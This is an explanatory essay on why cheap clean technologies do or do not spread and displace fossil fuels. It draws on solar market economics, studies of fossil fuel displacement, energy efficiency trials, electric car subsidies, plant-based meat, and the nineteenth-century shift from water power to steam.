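A developer considers both the cost of making electricity and the price it will sell for. In most power markets, the grid operator first uses the plants that are cheapest to run, and the last plant it needs in each hour sets the price for all of them. Solar farms have no fuel costs, so they run whenever the sun shines and displace gas plants, which lowers the price. Solar farms in the same region produce at about the same time, so they sell most of their power when the price is lowest, and each new farm lowers it further.

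The energy economist Lion Hirth measured the effect in *The Market Value of Variable Renewables* (2013). When wind supplies almost none of a region's electricity, its power sells for about 110 percent of the average price. At 30 percent of supply, it sells for 50 to 80 percent. Solar power falls to similar levels at a 15 percent share because its output is concentrated in fewer hours. Solar can therefore saturate the midday market long before it supplies most of the electricity.

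Traders call this percentage the capture rate. In 2025 it fell as low as 31 percent in Germany in June and 18 percent in Spain in May. Sometimes prices turn negative, and generators pay to put electricity on the grid. Spain had 494 hours of negative prices in 2025 and 700 in the first half of 2026. EFE attributes this to the rapid growth of solar and Spain's limited grid connections to France.

Suppose electricity in a sunny region sells for $20 per MWh during eight midday hours and $80 during the other sixteen, an average of $60. One developer is considering a solar farm with a levelised cost of $44 per MWh, IRENA's global average, and another a gas plant that would run only outside the midday hours.

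| Per MWh | Solar farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Share sold at midday, for $20 | 80% | 0% |
| Share sold at other times, for $80 | 20% | 100% |
| Average revenue | $32 | $80 |
| Levelised cost | $44 | $75 |
| Profit or loss | −$12 | $5 |

The solar farm's power is $31 per MWh cheaper to produce, but the farm loses money while the gas plant makes a profit. If the farm produces 200,000 MWh a year, its annual revenue falls $2.4 million short of its levelised cost. That cost includes the return that investors want, so they may still get some of their money back. An owner who has already built the farm will keep it running because sunshine is free, but nobody will want to build another.

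A battery could let the farm break even. If the developer uses it to move half of the midday output to the other hours, average revenue rises to $56 per MWh. If storage costs $30 for each MWh moved, the battery adds $12 to the average cost per MWh, bringing that also to $56.

Cheaper financing would help too. Suppose a solar farm costs $800,000 per megawatt to build and $6.50 per MWh to run, while a gas plant costs $1 million per megawatt to build and $59 per MWh for fuel and upkeep. Both last 25 years, and each megawatt of solar produces 2,000 MWh a year. On these figures, the costs in the table assume that investors want a return of 8 percent. At 4 percent, solar costs $32 per MWh and gas $70. Doubling the return from 4 to 8 percent raises the cost of solar by 37 percent but the cost of gas by only 7 percent, because most of the cost of gas power is fuel, which the owner buys over the life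 of the plant. Putra Adhiguna of the Energy Shift Institute, an Indonesian think tank, told AP that the cost of capital was still among the biggest obstacles to clean power in Southeast Asia.

At $32 the solar farm breaks even without a battery. A guaranteed price is one way to reach that point, because it makes borrowing cheaper, as it did in Germany. If a government guaranteed $32 and the farm's power kept selling for an average of $32, the guarantee would cost the government nothing over time. The government would still bear the risk that the price falls as others build more solar. This helps explain why ending a guarantee did so much damage in China, where Fishman says developers and banks are still working out how to finance solar projects without one.

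### Price or profit

Brett Christophers, a geographer at Uppsala University, argues in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024) that the spread of renewables depends on how profitable they are rather than how cheap they are. Private companies build most power plants in market economies, and they build for profit. When solar gets cheaper, rival developers bid down the price of its electricity, so most of the saving goes to whoever buys the power. This leaves developers with thin, unpredictable profits, which banks dislike. Developers therefore look for a government to guarantee their revenue, or a large company to sign a long contract. Christophers concludes that renewables still depend on the state despite their low cost, and would prefer governments to own the plants.

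Economists usually reply that competition should produce thin profits. An industry can still grow quickly if those profits cover the cost of capital, and solar had a record year in 2025. A guarantee also isn't always a subsidy, as the $32 example shows. Investors can learn from low midday prices that a region now needs batteries or power lines more than another solar farm. If the problem is that fossil plants don't pay for their pollution, economists would rather tax carbon than have the state take over the industry. But a carbon tax raises the electricity price only in hours when a fossil plant sets it, so it would do little for a solar farm at noon in a region already full of solar.

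Christophers seems to be right about profit. Europe's market for long-term power contracts slowed markedly in 2025 because buyers didn't want to commit to a price when midday power was so cheap, and developers turned to government auctions instead. The argument fits Pakistan less well, since most solar owners there use the power themselves and profit through lower electricity bills.

The case for public ownership is weaker. Governments can usually borrow cheaply, but a public solar farm would sell its power at the same low midday prices as a private one. State-owned companies already build many of China's large solar farms, but installations there still collapsed.

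### Politics after parity

Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *The political logics of clean energy transitions*, expected governments to still matter after clean power became cheap. They divided the learning curve into three stages. At first a new technology is expensive and rare, and it can win subsidies with little opposition because it threatens nobody. As it spreads, the subsidies cost more and fossil fuel companies begin to resist. Once it is cheap, subsidies become unnecessary and hard to defend.

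In that last stage, a technology that fits into the existing system, such as a hybrid car, may need no more help. But solar power needs new power lines, storage and market rules, and somebody has to win the political argument for them. Companies that stand to lose from solar can also use politics to hold it back. When rooftop solar began to threaten American electricity companies, they lobbied, with considerable success, to reduce what panel owners earned from selling power.

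The three political scientists drew on more than 300 interviews, mostly about North America and Europe. They built the theory from the same cases they use to illustrate it, so events since 2018 are a better test. China and Pakistan fit the theory well, since both withdrew support after solar had become cheap and common. Pakistan also had a reason other than lobbying to withdraw support. Solar owners buy less from the grid, so other customers have to cover more of its fixed costs. According to a model presented to the Pakistani regulator in November 2025, prices for everyone else could rise by 31 percent if people generated 15 percent of the country's electricity for themselves.

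The United States only partly fits this pattern. Its government let subsidies lapse, but it also made permits harder to get and raised tariffs on Chinese goods, including solar panels. Pakistan put a 10 percent tax on imported panels in 2025. A cheap technology has less need of subsidies, but governments can still make it expensive or difficult to install.

Australia is an example of how government support can still help once clean power is cheapest. It already had more solar power per person than any other country, so another subsidy for panels would mostly have added to the midday surplus. The government subsidised batteries instead. Households installed more than 10 gigawatt-hours of storage in less than a year, and gas plants have begun to generate less in the evening.

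## Does cheap clean energy displace fossil fuels?

Solar power can spread quickly without reducing the amount of coal a country burns, if it only meets new demand. It may still have helped, because without it the country might have built more coal plants. Displacement is the difference between the fossil fuels people burn and what they would have burned without the clean technology, so it can be large even while fossil fuel use is rising. But the climate responds to the total amount burned, so fossil fuel use still has to fall.

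### Why old coal plants keep running

A company deciding whether to build a power plant considers its full cost, including construction. Once the plant is built, the construction money is gone whether or not the plant runs, so the owner will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and upkeep.

Suppose electricity from new solar costs $44 per MWh, IRENA's average for 2025, and electricity from a new coal plant costs $75 per MWh, $40 for construction and $35 for fuel and upkeep. This comparison ignores the cost of storage.

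- To meet new demand, a power company compares $44 with $75 and builds solar.
- To replace a coal plant it already owns, it compares $44 with $35 and keeps the coal plant.

If a country gets all its electricity from coal, 100 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) a year, and solar meets demand growth of 5 TWh a year, solar will supply a third of the country's electricity after ten years. The coal plants will still generate 100 TWh a year. A power company would build solar to replace them only if solar cost less than $35 per MWh.

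Once a solar farm is running, though, the grid operator uses its power before any coal plant's. If demand then grows more slowly than developers expected, the coal plants lose sales.

Coal plants may lose sales without closing. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks coal plants, found that the world's coal capacity rose 3.5 percent in 2025 while its use fell 0.6 percent, according to Investor.bg's *Глобалният капацитет на въглищни електроцентрали расте през 2025 г*, so the average plant ran about 4 percent less. Nearly 70 percent of the capacity due to retire that year is still operating, largely because governments worry about energy security. A backup plant does much less harm than one that runs all year, but its owner can burn more coal whenever gas becomes expensive or a drought cuts hydropower.

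### York's estimate

The sociologist York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used data on 132 countries from 1960 to 2009 to measure how much displacement had actually happened. In simplified form, he estimated this equation:

fossil energy per person = β × other energy per person + effect of income + country effect + year effect

A β of −1 means that each unit of nuclear, hydroelectric or other non-fossil energy replaces a whole unit of fossil energy, while a β of 0 means that it replaces none. The country effect covers lasting differences between countries, such as geology, and the year effect covers changes that affect all countries at once, such as a jump in the world oil price. York also ran a version with further controls for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population.

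| Type of non-fossil energy | β, controlling for income | β, with further controls |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity | −0.089 | −0.079 |
| Nuclear | −0.221 | −0.163 |
| Hydropower | −0.099 | −0.086 |
| Other renewables | about 0 | about 0 |
| All energy, including fuels | −0.128 | −0.219 |

The first figure implies that a country has to generate 11 MWh of non-fossil electricity to avoid 1 MWh of fossil electricity. The results were similar in every decade and in richer and poorer countries. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study of 146 countries up to 2021, also found only partial displacement, but the rates were higher in middle-ranking economies than in dominant ones.

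The main weakness of York's method is that income is a poor measure of electricity demand. If a country builds aluminium smelters, or its people buy air conditioners, it may need more hydropower and more coal power at the same level of income. The two then rise together in the data, which pushes β towards zero even if every dam displaced some coal. In poor countries, as BBC's *Fossil fuels* points out, renewables may replace nothing because people had no electricity before. That also lowers the estimate, though supplying electricity to people who had none is hardly a failure.

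The result for other renewables is very weak evidence because they made up less than 4 percent of non-fossil energy at the time. York warns that their effect was hard to judge at such a small scale.

### Did coal ever replace wood?

In *More and More and More*, the historian Fressoz (2024) goes further than York and argues that the familiar transition from wood to coal to oil never happened. People burn about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, and they burn more coal, oil and gas than ever. Historians of energy tend to miss this because they chart each fuel's share of the total instead of the amount burned.

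Fressoz's explanation is that fuels depend on each other. In the early twentieth century, British coal mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, compared with the 3.6 million the British had burned as firewood a century earlier, he says in CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025). Oil then made wood cheaper by powering chainsaws and lumber trucks. It also increased demand for coal, since Ford needed seven tons of coal to build a car in the 1930s, Fressoz told the climate news outlet Drilled.

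*Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (Jacobin, 2026) replies that the rising totals mostly reflect industrialisation and an eightfold increase in population since 1800, neither of which will go on forever. Fressoz's own book also contains cases of replacement. Mines had mostly switched from wooden props to metal ones by the mid-twentieth century, and American tractors freed 35 million hectares that had grown feed for horses and mules. The reviewer in the London Review of Books accepts the history but regrets that it stops in the early 1990s and concentrates on the West, since China now drives both emissions and clean energy.

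We also can't tell from rising totals what would have happened without the newer fuel. To get the same heat without coal, Britain in 1900 would have needed far more wood than its mines used. So coal displaced a lot of wood in the sense that York tried to measure, even if Britain's forests didn't benefit.

Fressoz accepts that a transition can happen in electricity, and he doesn't argue that the lack of past transitions makes one impossible. His history is good evidence against the idea that cheap new fuels have always driven out old ones. It is weaker evidence about whether solar power will displace fossil fuels, because solar power depends much less on fossil fuels than coal mining did on timber, and because governments can combine it with rules against burning coal.

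### Electricity in 2025

The best evidence of displacement so far comes from the *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual report by the energy think tank Ember. In 2025, low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh and electricity demand by 849 TWh, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2 percent. Solar alone grew by 636 TWh, and solar and wind together met 99 percent of the growth in demand. Renewables supplied 33.8 percent of the world's electricity and coal 33.0 percent, the first time in about a century that renewables had supplied more than coal.

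Fossil generation had stayed flat or fallen in only four other years this century. Ember attributes those earlier falls to economic crises and other one-off events, and this one to the growth of clean power (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*).

That seems broadly right, but the margin was very thin. Demand grew by about 2.7 percent, and if it had grown by 2.9 percent, fossil generation wouldn't have fallen. India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh, helped by good rains for hydropower and unusually slow demand growth, and China's fell by 56 TWh. Those declines total 108 TWh, so fossil generation in the rest of the world must have risen by 70 TWh.

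York's estimate fits these figures badly. With a β of −0.089, the extra 887 TWh of low-carbon power would have displaced only 79 TWh of fossil power. Without that extra power, fossil generation would have risen by 41 TWh, and the world's electricity use would have grown by 41 TWh instead of 849. It is hard to believe that people would have given up almost all of that growth rather than burn more coal and gas. Displacement today is probably much closer to one for one than York found.

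Fossil generation can easily start rising again when demand outgrows clean power, as happened in China in 2026. Thermal generation, which is mostly coal, was 3.4 percent higher in the first five months than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *China's coal power on the rise again in 2026, reversing first-in-a-decade decline* (2026). Clean power fell behind demand because winds were weak, western solar farms wasted much of their output and developers were installing less. Yet in the first half of the year, coal's share of Chinese electricity fell below 50 percent for the first time, according to Global Times' *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). In the third quarter, China's total coal use fell by 3.3 percent, partly because the weather was mild.

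### Oil, heat and industry

Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use. *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that coal, oil and gas consumption each reached a record high in 2025 when uses other than electricity are included. Total coal use rose by 0.7 percent even though power plants generated less electricity from coal, so the growth probably came mostly from industry.

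Fossil fuels made up 86 percent of the world's primary energy, which counts the energy in fuel before anyone burns it. That figure overstates how much clean energy it would take to replace them, because about two-thirds of primary energy is lost as waste heat. In transport, 105 units of energy, nearly all of it from oil, do only 20 units of useful work. Electric motors waste much less, so replacing the oil would take far fewer than 105 units of electricity.

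Cheap solar power can therefore meet more of the demand for energy if more things run on electricity. AP reports that about 80 countries at COP31, the 2026 UN climate summit, backed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35 percent by 2035, though the summit failed to agree on reducing fossil fuels. Electric cars use grid electricity instead of petrol, so in a country with a lot of coal power, extra coal use offsets some of the oil saved.

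The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity could cut about 60 percent of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The other 40 percent comes from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and agriculture, where the clean option usually costs more. The electricity record doesn't show what will happen in these sectors once clean technology becomes cheap there.

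Across the whole energy system, growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to research described in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The remaining third still adds to emissions every year.

### How lower prices undo some of the gain

When energy gets cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, but Fressoz points out that in the 2000s car headlights alone used much more oil than the whole world did in 1900, when almost everyone who used oil used it for lighting.

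A simple model shows how rebound limits displacement. In a market that is still mostly fossil, one extra unit of clean energy displaces this much fossil energy:

displacement = s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which fossil producers cut output when the price falls by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which buyers increase their use. If s is 1 and d is 0.3, then 100 MWh of new solar power replaces 77 MWh of fossil power and adds 23 MWh to total use. The added use does little harm if solar power supplies it, but those 23 MWh don't replace any coal. York's figure of 0.089 would require buyers to respond about ten times as strongly as producers, which is another reason to doubt it.

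Fuel prices create a second feedback. When power plants buy less coal and gas, the price of those fuels falls and other buyers burn more. By the same formula, if fuel producers cut output by 0.6 percent for each 1 percent fall in price and other buyers use 0.3 percent more, a third of the saved fuel gets burned elsewhere. The original 100 MWh of solar power then displaces only about 51 MWh worth of fossil fuel. These elasticities are made up, and the real ones vary by fuel and country. York's method would miss most of this feedback because the year effect absorbs changes in world fuel prices.

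### Acting on the fossil fuel itself

A carbon price can make building new solar cheaper than running an old coal plant. A coal plant emits about a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a price of $10 a ton raises the running cost in the earlier example from $35 to $45 per MWh. Solar at $44 is then worth building even if demand isn't growing.

A $10 subsidy would also tip that decision, by cutting the cost of solar to $34. But the government would pay the same subsidy for solar power that ran a new air conditioner and replaced no coal. The subsidy also tends to make electricity cheaper, which adds to the rebound. A plant owner can avoid a carbon price only by emitting less, and buyers who face higher prices use less energy. A carbon price that covers the whole economy also reaches steelworks and boilers that solar farms can't replace.

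A closure rule is more direct than a tax, because a closed plant burns nothing whatever the price of solar, though other plants may burn more to make up for it. Britain stopped burning coal for electricity in 2024, but its huge Drax power station now burns wood pellets from North America. Neither a tax nor a ban prevents the fuel-price feedback abroad, because a country that uses less coal leaves more of it for everyone else.

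Fossil fuel use can also fall because the fuel itself becomes expensive or hard to get, as oil did during the Iran war. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects that emissions from oil will fall by 1.9 percent this year. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that a sharp drop in oil use reduced China's total emissions by 1 percent in the second quarter. But the war made gas scarce too, and Chinese power companies burned more coal in its place. A carbon price would discourage that switch, because coal emits more carbon than gas for the same electricity.

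York concluded that taxing carbon would probably reduce fossil fuel use much more than adding clean energy would, but he didn't test this by comparing countries with and without carbon taxes. In *The Citizen's Guide to Climate Success*, Jaccard worries that saying renewables are cheaper makes people think such policies are unnecessary. He adds that the claim is false once the cost of storage is included. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20 percent in 2024 and another 45 percent in 2025, which weakens his point about storage. His worry about policy still makes sense because many coal plants are still cheap to run.

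Cheap solar does make these policies much less expensive. With solar at $44 per MWh, replacing the coal plant in the example costs an extra $9 per MWh, or about $9 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. In 2010, when solar cost about $400 per MWh, the extra cost would have been about $365.

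## Why do households and firms pass over technologies that would save them money?

The owner of an old coal plant keeps it running because replacing it would cost more, which fits the claim that technologies spread because they are cheap. The claim is harder to reconcile with people turning down a technology that would leave them better off. Insulation is probably the hardest case, because many American households decline it even when the government pays the full cost.

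### Free insulation in Michigan

The US Weatherization Assistance Program insulates the homes of low-income families, seals draughts and replaces old furnaces. It has served more than 7 million households since 1976. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, tested whether more families would take part if someone helped them apply. They chose more than 30,000 Michigan households that probably qualified and encouraged a random quarter of them to apply. The rest could still apply, but the researchers didn't contact them.

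Field staff made almost 7,000 home visits and spoke in person with nearly two-thirds of the chosen households. They followed up with about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 more visits to help with the paperwork, and sometimes drove people to the agency's office. Of the chosen households, 15 percent applied, compared with 2 percent of the others. Just under 6 percent received the improvements, compared with less than 1 percent of the others. The campaign cost over $1,000 for each home that received them, about a fifth of the value of the work.

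The work also saved much less energy than expected. Before it begins, an auditor enters the details of the house into a computer program, which approves only those improvements whose predicted savings exceed their cost. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, checked these predictions against the households' actual energy use. People who apply for free insulation may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared everyone they had encouraged with everyone they hadn't:

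saving per insulated home = difference in average energy use ÷ difference in share of homes insulated

For example, if the encouraged group used 1 percent less energy and its share of insulated homes was 5 percentage points higher, insulation must have cut energy use in those additional homes by about 20 percent on average. That is close to what the study found.

| Per home | Predicted | Actual |
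|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year (million BTU) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved each year | $653 | $233 |
| Yearly return over 16 years, if the household had paid | 12% | −2.3% |

The improvements cost $4,585 on average in these homes and saved $233 a year. A household that paid for them itself wouldn't get its money back within 16 years, even ignoring interest. So some of the savings that people seemed to be passing up didn't exist.

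A likely explanation is that the software overestimated how much energy the homes wasted before the improvements, since its figure for their earlier gas use was more than 25 percent too high. Families may also have used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer, but surveyors measured the temperature inside 688 homes and found no clear difference between those with and without the improvements.

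NASCSP, an association of the state officials who run such programmes, called the study "seriously flawed" and said it gave an unbalanced picture of the benefits. Warmer homes might improve health, for example, and the Department of Energy valued the avoided deaths at nearly $5,000 per home. Fowlie and colleagues reply that this estimate relies on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or cold. Answers to that question are weak evidence for such a large benefit, but they don't show that the benefit is zero.

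### The energy efficiency gap

Economists use the term "energy efficiency gap" for the difference between the investments that appear to save people money and the ones people make. Governments have relied on closing this gap. In a 2013 IEA plan for limiting warming to 2°C, more efficient energy use provided 49 percent of the emissions cuts in 2020.

There are five common explanations for the gap:

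- **Hidden costs.** People have to fill in forms, wait at home for builders and put up with the mess.
- **Landlords.** A landlord would pay for the insulation, but the tenant pays the heating bill and gets the savings.
- **Credit.** A household may be unable to borrow the money, or may have to pay so much interest that the investment isn't worthwhile. The cost of capital holds back solar farms in the same way.
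- **Inattention.** People don't know about the savings, or don't think about them.
- **Overestimated savings.** The investment was never as good as it looked.

Lack of credit can't explain the refusals in Michigan, because the households had nothing to pay. Nor can conflicts between landlords and tenants, since applicants had to show the deeds to their homes. Both problems may still matter elsewhere. Where households do have to pay, someone with credit card debt at 20 percent would do better to pay off the card, even if the predicted 12 percent return were real.

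Inattention probably partly explains why so few people applied without encouragement, since applications rose from 2 to 15 percent when staff contacted people. But even when staff spoke to households in person, fewer than a quarter applied. In another experiment, with 100,000 American households, economists found no evidence that poor information or inattention reduced participation in efficiency programmes. Actual savings in that experiment were 58 percent of those predicted.

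Overestimated savings help explain why households rarely buy these improvements with their own money. They don't explain why people refuse free improvements, because even $233 a year for 16 years is worth about $2,350 today at a discount rate of 6 percent. But only about 40 percent of the encouraged applicants received the improvements, so an application was worth about $940 on average.

To apply, a family had to collect its utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the home and a social security card for everyone who lived there. It could then wait more than a year for an energy audit, and the building work came after that. Many families may have decided that an uncertain $940, spread over 16 years, wasn't worth the trouble. The time and effort involved are therefore the most likely explanation for the refusals, but the researchers inferred this burden from people's choices and didn't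 measure it. Some families may instead have doubted that anything would come of applying.

### Bed nets in Kenya

Small differences in price can greatly affect how many people adopt a technology when its hidden costs are low. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, randomised the price at which Kenyan prenatal clinics sold pregnant women insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. Many aid programmes charged a small fee for such products, on the theory that people who pay for a product are more likely to need it and use it.

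According to J-PAL, a research network based at MIT, the results imply that demand for nets is 75 percent lower at $0.75, the usual subsidised price in Kenya at the time, than when they are free. Even the highest price in the trial covered only a tenth of the cost of a net. Price elasticity can't describe this drop, because any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms.

Cohen and Dupas also sent researchers to some of the women's homes to see whether they were using the nets. Women who had received free nets were no less likely to use them than women who had paid. So charging a fee kept many women from getting a net and did not reduce waste.

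Suppose a net costs a charity $7 and 100 women visit a clinic. If nets are free and every woman takes one, the charity spends $700. At $0.75, about 25 women buy a net and the charity spends $156. The fee saves the charity 75 cents per net but leaves 75 women without one. Widespread use of nets also protects neighbours by reducing malaria in the area. J-PAL says this trial and others like it helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health products.

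A zero price worked much better in Kenya than in Michigan, probably because the Kenyan women were already at the clinic and could take a net home. The two trials are consistent if people weigh the money and effort required now against later benefits. Subsidizing the purchase price can remove the only important obstacle to getting a bed net but do little about the main obstacle to getting insulation.

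### Electric cars

The cost of an electric car depends on its purchase price, any subsidy and its running costs, which vary with where the owner can charge it. Suppose an American drives 12,000 miles a year and keeps a car for six years. Petrol costs $4.50 a gallon, roughly the price in September 2026, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at home or 45 cents at a public charger. The petrol car does 30 miles per gallon, the hybrid 45, and the electric car 3 miles per kilowatt-hour. The car prices are hypothetical, but the $7,500 tax credit is the maximum American buyers could get before the credit ended.

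| Car | Price | Fuel for six years | Total | Total with tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | $35,000 | $10,800 | $45,800 | not eligible |
| Hybrid | $37,000 | $7,200 | $44,200 | not eligible |
| Electric, charged at home | $42,000 | $4,080 | $46,080 | $38,580 |
| Electric, public chargers | $42,000 | $10,800 | $52,800 | $45,300 |

For someone who can charge at home, the electric car is easily the cheapest with the credit, and the hybrid is cheapest without it. For a driver who depends on public chargers, the hybrid is cheapest with or without the credit. Charging at home saves $6,720, almost as much as the credit. A buyer who ignores running costs would choose the petrol car once the credit ends. The example leaves out repairs and resale value, which could change the ranking.

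The real credit ended on 30 September 2025, and American buyers seem to have responded much as the example suggests. NEPM's *One year after the end of the EV tax credit* (2026) reports that hybrid sales rose almost 27 percent in the past year. Expensive petrol probably helped, since hybrid sales jumped in March, just after the Iran war began. Battery electric cars fell from a record 12 percent of new vehicle sales in September 2025 to 6 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EIA (2026).

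That comparison exaggerates the effect of ending the credit, because many people bought their cars early to get it, which raised sales before the deadline and lowered them afterwards. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record EV sales in the US as tax credit disappears* describes a surge in consumer interest after the July announcement that the credit would end. Americans bought 262,649 electric cars in the third quarter of 2026, down 39.5 percent from the rush a year earlier, according to AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026).

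Comparing second quarters is fairer, because the second quarter of 2025 came before the announcement. InsideEVs' *U.S. EV Sales Rebound To Their Highest Level* (2026) reports a fall of 20.5 percent. By the spring of 2026, most early purchases probably no longer affected the figures, so the lasting fall is probably nearer 20 percent than 40.

If buyers had to pay the whole $7,500, the price of the car in the example rose by 22 percent, which suggests a price elasticity of about −0.9. The true response to price may well be stronger, because expensive petrol and new models were supporting sales in 2026 and carmakers could replace some of the credit with their own discounts. José Muñoz, who runs Hyundai, said in InsideEVs' *One Year Without EV Tax Credits* (2026) that the company had to add the incentive itself, lose sales or do something in between. But the government also weakened the fuel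 economy rules that had given carmakers a reason to sell more electric cars, which may explain some of the fall in sales.

Germany ended its subsidy for electric cars in 2023. Sales fell by more than half the following month but then recovered steadily, and in August 2026 they were the second highest on record, according to UA.News' *US electric vehicle market share rises to 6.1%* (2026). The initial drop mostly shows that people bought early to get the subsidy. But the recovery doesn't show what buyers would do without policy support, because EU emission limits still push carmakers to sell electric cars, and Germany introduced a new subsidy for lower-income households in 2026.

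Better cars also attract buyers. American sales of Toyota's bZ and the Lexus RZ roughly doubled after Toyota gave them larger batteries, faster charging and ports like Tesla's. Toyota made these changes together, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to charging.

### Plant-based meat

Supporters of plant-based meat often compare it with solar power. Many hope it will replace animal meat once the two match on price, taste and convenience. *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Would Not Currently Replace Meat* (Peacock 2024) reviewed surveys, experiments and commercial launches and found no support for this hope, given current consumer preferences.

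In ten experiments with hypothetical choices, between 11 and 66 percent of people preferred a meat alternative over conventional meat. The questions differed a lot, with some describing the product only as "meat-like", and people may not have believed that it would taste as good. Most of the figures were below half, but all were far above plant-based meat's current share of about 1 percent. The results suggest that, if people do what they say they would, alternatives that match meat could sell many times more than they do now without replacing most conventional meat.

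A field trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, added a plant-based beef substitute made by Impossible Foods to a campus menu for ten weeks. In one analysis, the Impossible dishes' share of sales rose 5 percentage points, while beef's fell only 0.3. In another, Impossible's share rose 11.4 points and beef's fell 4. So between 6 and 35 percent of the new sales replaced beef dishes. Some of the rest may have replaced chicken, and some probably replaced vegetarian dishes, which would do little for animals or the climate.

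The trial didn't really test equal taste, however, because it compared imitation ground beef with cubed steak. About 90 percent of the surveyed students who had tried the Impossible option agreed at least somewhat that it was delicious, but only 11 percent of those who hadn't tried it expected it to be. The commercial launches didn't test equal prices either. Burger King introduced its Impossible Whopper at $5.99, compared with $4.19 for the ordinary one.

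Supporters of plant-based meat reply that solar panels were also once a luxury for enthusiasts. A poll in 1990 might have found people as reluctant to switch to solar power as they are to give up meat now. If meat substitutes became cheap and normal, as solar panels did, today's preferences would poorly predict what people will eat in 30 years.

This is a good reason not to treat current preferences as permanent, but the comparison with solar has two weaknesses. Solar panels and coal plants supply the same electricity, so a household doesn't have to like solar power, while anyone eating a burger can notice the difference. Solar is also a success, and someone who picked nuclear power as the example would expect much less of a new technology.

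Many supporters now say that matching meat on price and taste is necessary but not enough, because people must also find the product familiar and healthy. This claim is more plausible but harder to test, a problem it shares with ITIF's broad definition of performance.

Newer research on prices hasn't settled whether making plant-based products cheaper reduces meat and dairy consumption. In the version of the review published in *Appetite* in 2026, Peacock reports that estimates disagree, and some suggest that people would consume more meat or dairy. Some shoppers may spend what they save on more food, including meat, though random error could also produce those estimates.

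### Steam and water power

Businesses also sometimes pass over cheaper technologies, though they generally watch their costs more closely than households do. *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (Malm 2013) argues that cotton manufacturers in early nineteenth-century Britain moved from water power to steam while water was still cheaper. In 1800 British cotton mills had about a thousand water wheels and only 84 steam engines from Boulton & Watt, the leading maker. Steam overtook water in the 1830s, yet the historian Stanley Chapman estimated that in 1840 one horsepower cost a mill £86 from steam and £59 from water.

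Malm argues that the manufacturers wanted control over workers. Water wheels had to stand beside suitable streams, often far from any town. The owner of a remote mill had to recruit workers from elsewhere and build them houses, a shop and perhaps a church. After Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, strikes spread through the industry. The Ashworth brothers struggled to replace the strike leaders they sacked at their water-powered mills in 1830. The Manchester firm McConnel & Kennedy, which used steam, boasted that it replaced workers who hadn't appeared by eight or nine on Monday morning.

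This doesn't show that manufacturers ignored costs. In 1826 a cotton spinner calculated in a Glasgow magazine that water power was £1.50 cheaper per horsepower, even after paying to transport materials to a remote mill. But he thought the expense of building a village and finding workers would exceed the saving. Water power could be cheaper even when cloth made with it was more expensive. Malm sees a struggle for power over workers, while an economist might see a manufacturer minimising total costs. The evidence fits both descriptions fairly well.

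Historians also dispute how much water power was available. Malm relies on a 1983 study by Robert Gordon, which found that mills used only 3.4 percent of the potential power of the Irwell, the main river through Manchester's cotton district, and 7.2 percent on its tributary the Spodden. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) made new estimates in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*, using better maps of the land, climate records and the locations of old mills. They agree that Britain as a whole had plenty of water power, with most counties using less than 2 percent of it. But they estimate that mills used about 40 percent on the Irwell and more than 57 percent on the Spodden, because the 57 percent figure assumes that mills wasted none of the water's energy, which is impossible.

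Modern studies suggest that harnessing more of a river's power becomes much more expensive once about a quarter is in use. The £59 estimate for water may therefore describe mills that already had good sites, while a newcomer near Manchester would have had to pay much more or go elsewhere. Water power was also unreliable in dry weather, and new limits on working hours made it harder to make up the lost time. Many mills used steam engines to pump water back to their wheels before they switched fully to steam. Jonell and colleagues conclude that scarce water encouraged the switch around Manchester but that other regions need a different explanation.

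Malm's explanation fits Scotland better. The engineer Robert Thom built a system of reservoirs and channels at Greenock that could power dozens of mills. In 1834 steam power in Glasgow cost nearly seven times as much as Thom's water power, but about thirty of the mill sites still had no tenant. Thom attributed the vacancies to Glasgow's trained workforce, which manufacturers apparently valued more than cheap power.

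## What spreads technologies that protect others but only add cost?

A free bed net protects the woman who takes it home, but a smokestack scrubber does nothing for the power company that buys it. A company will install an add-on only if:

benefit to the company + penalty for going without ≥ cost

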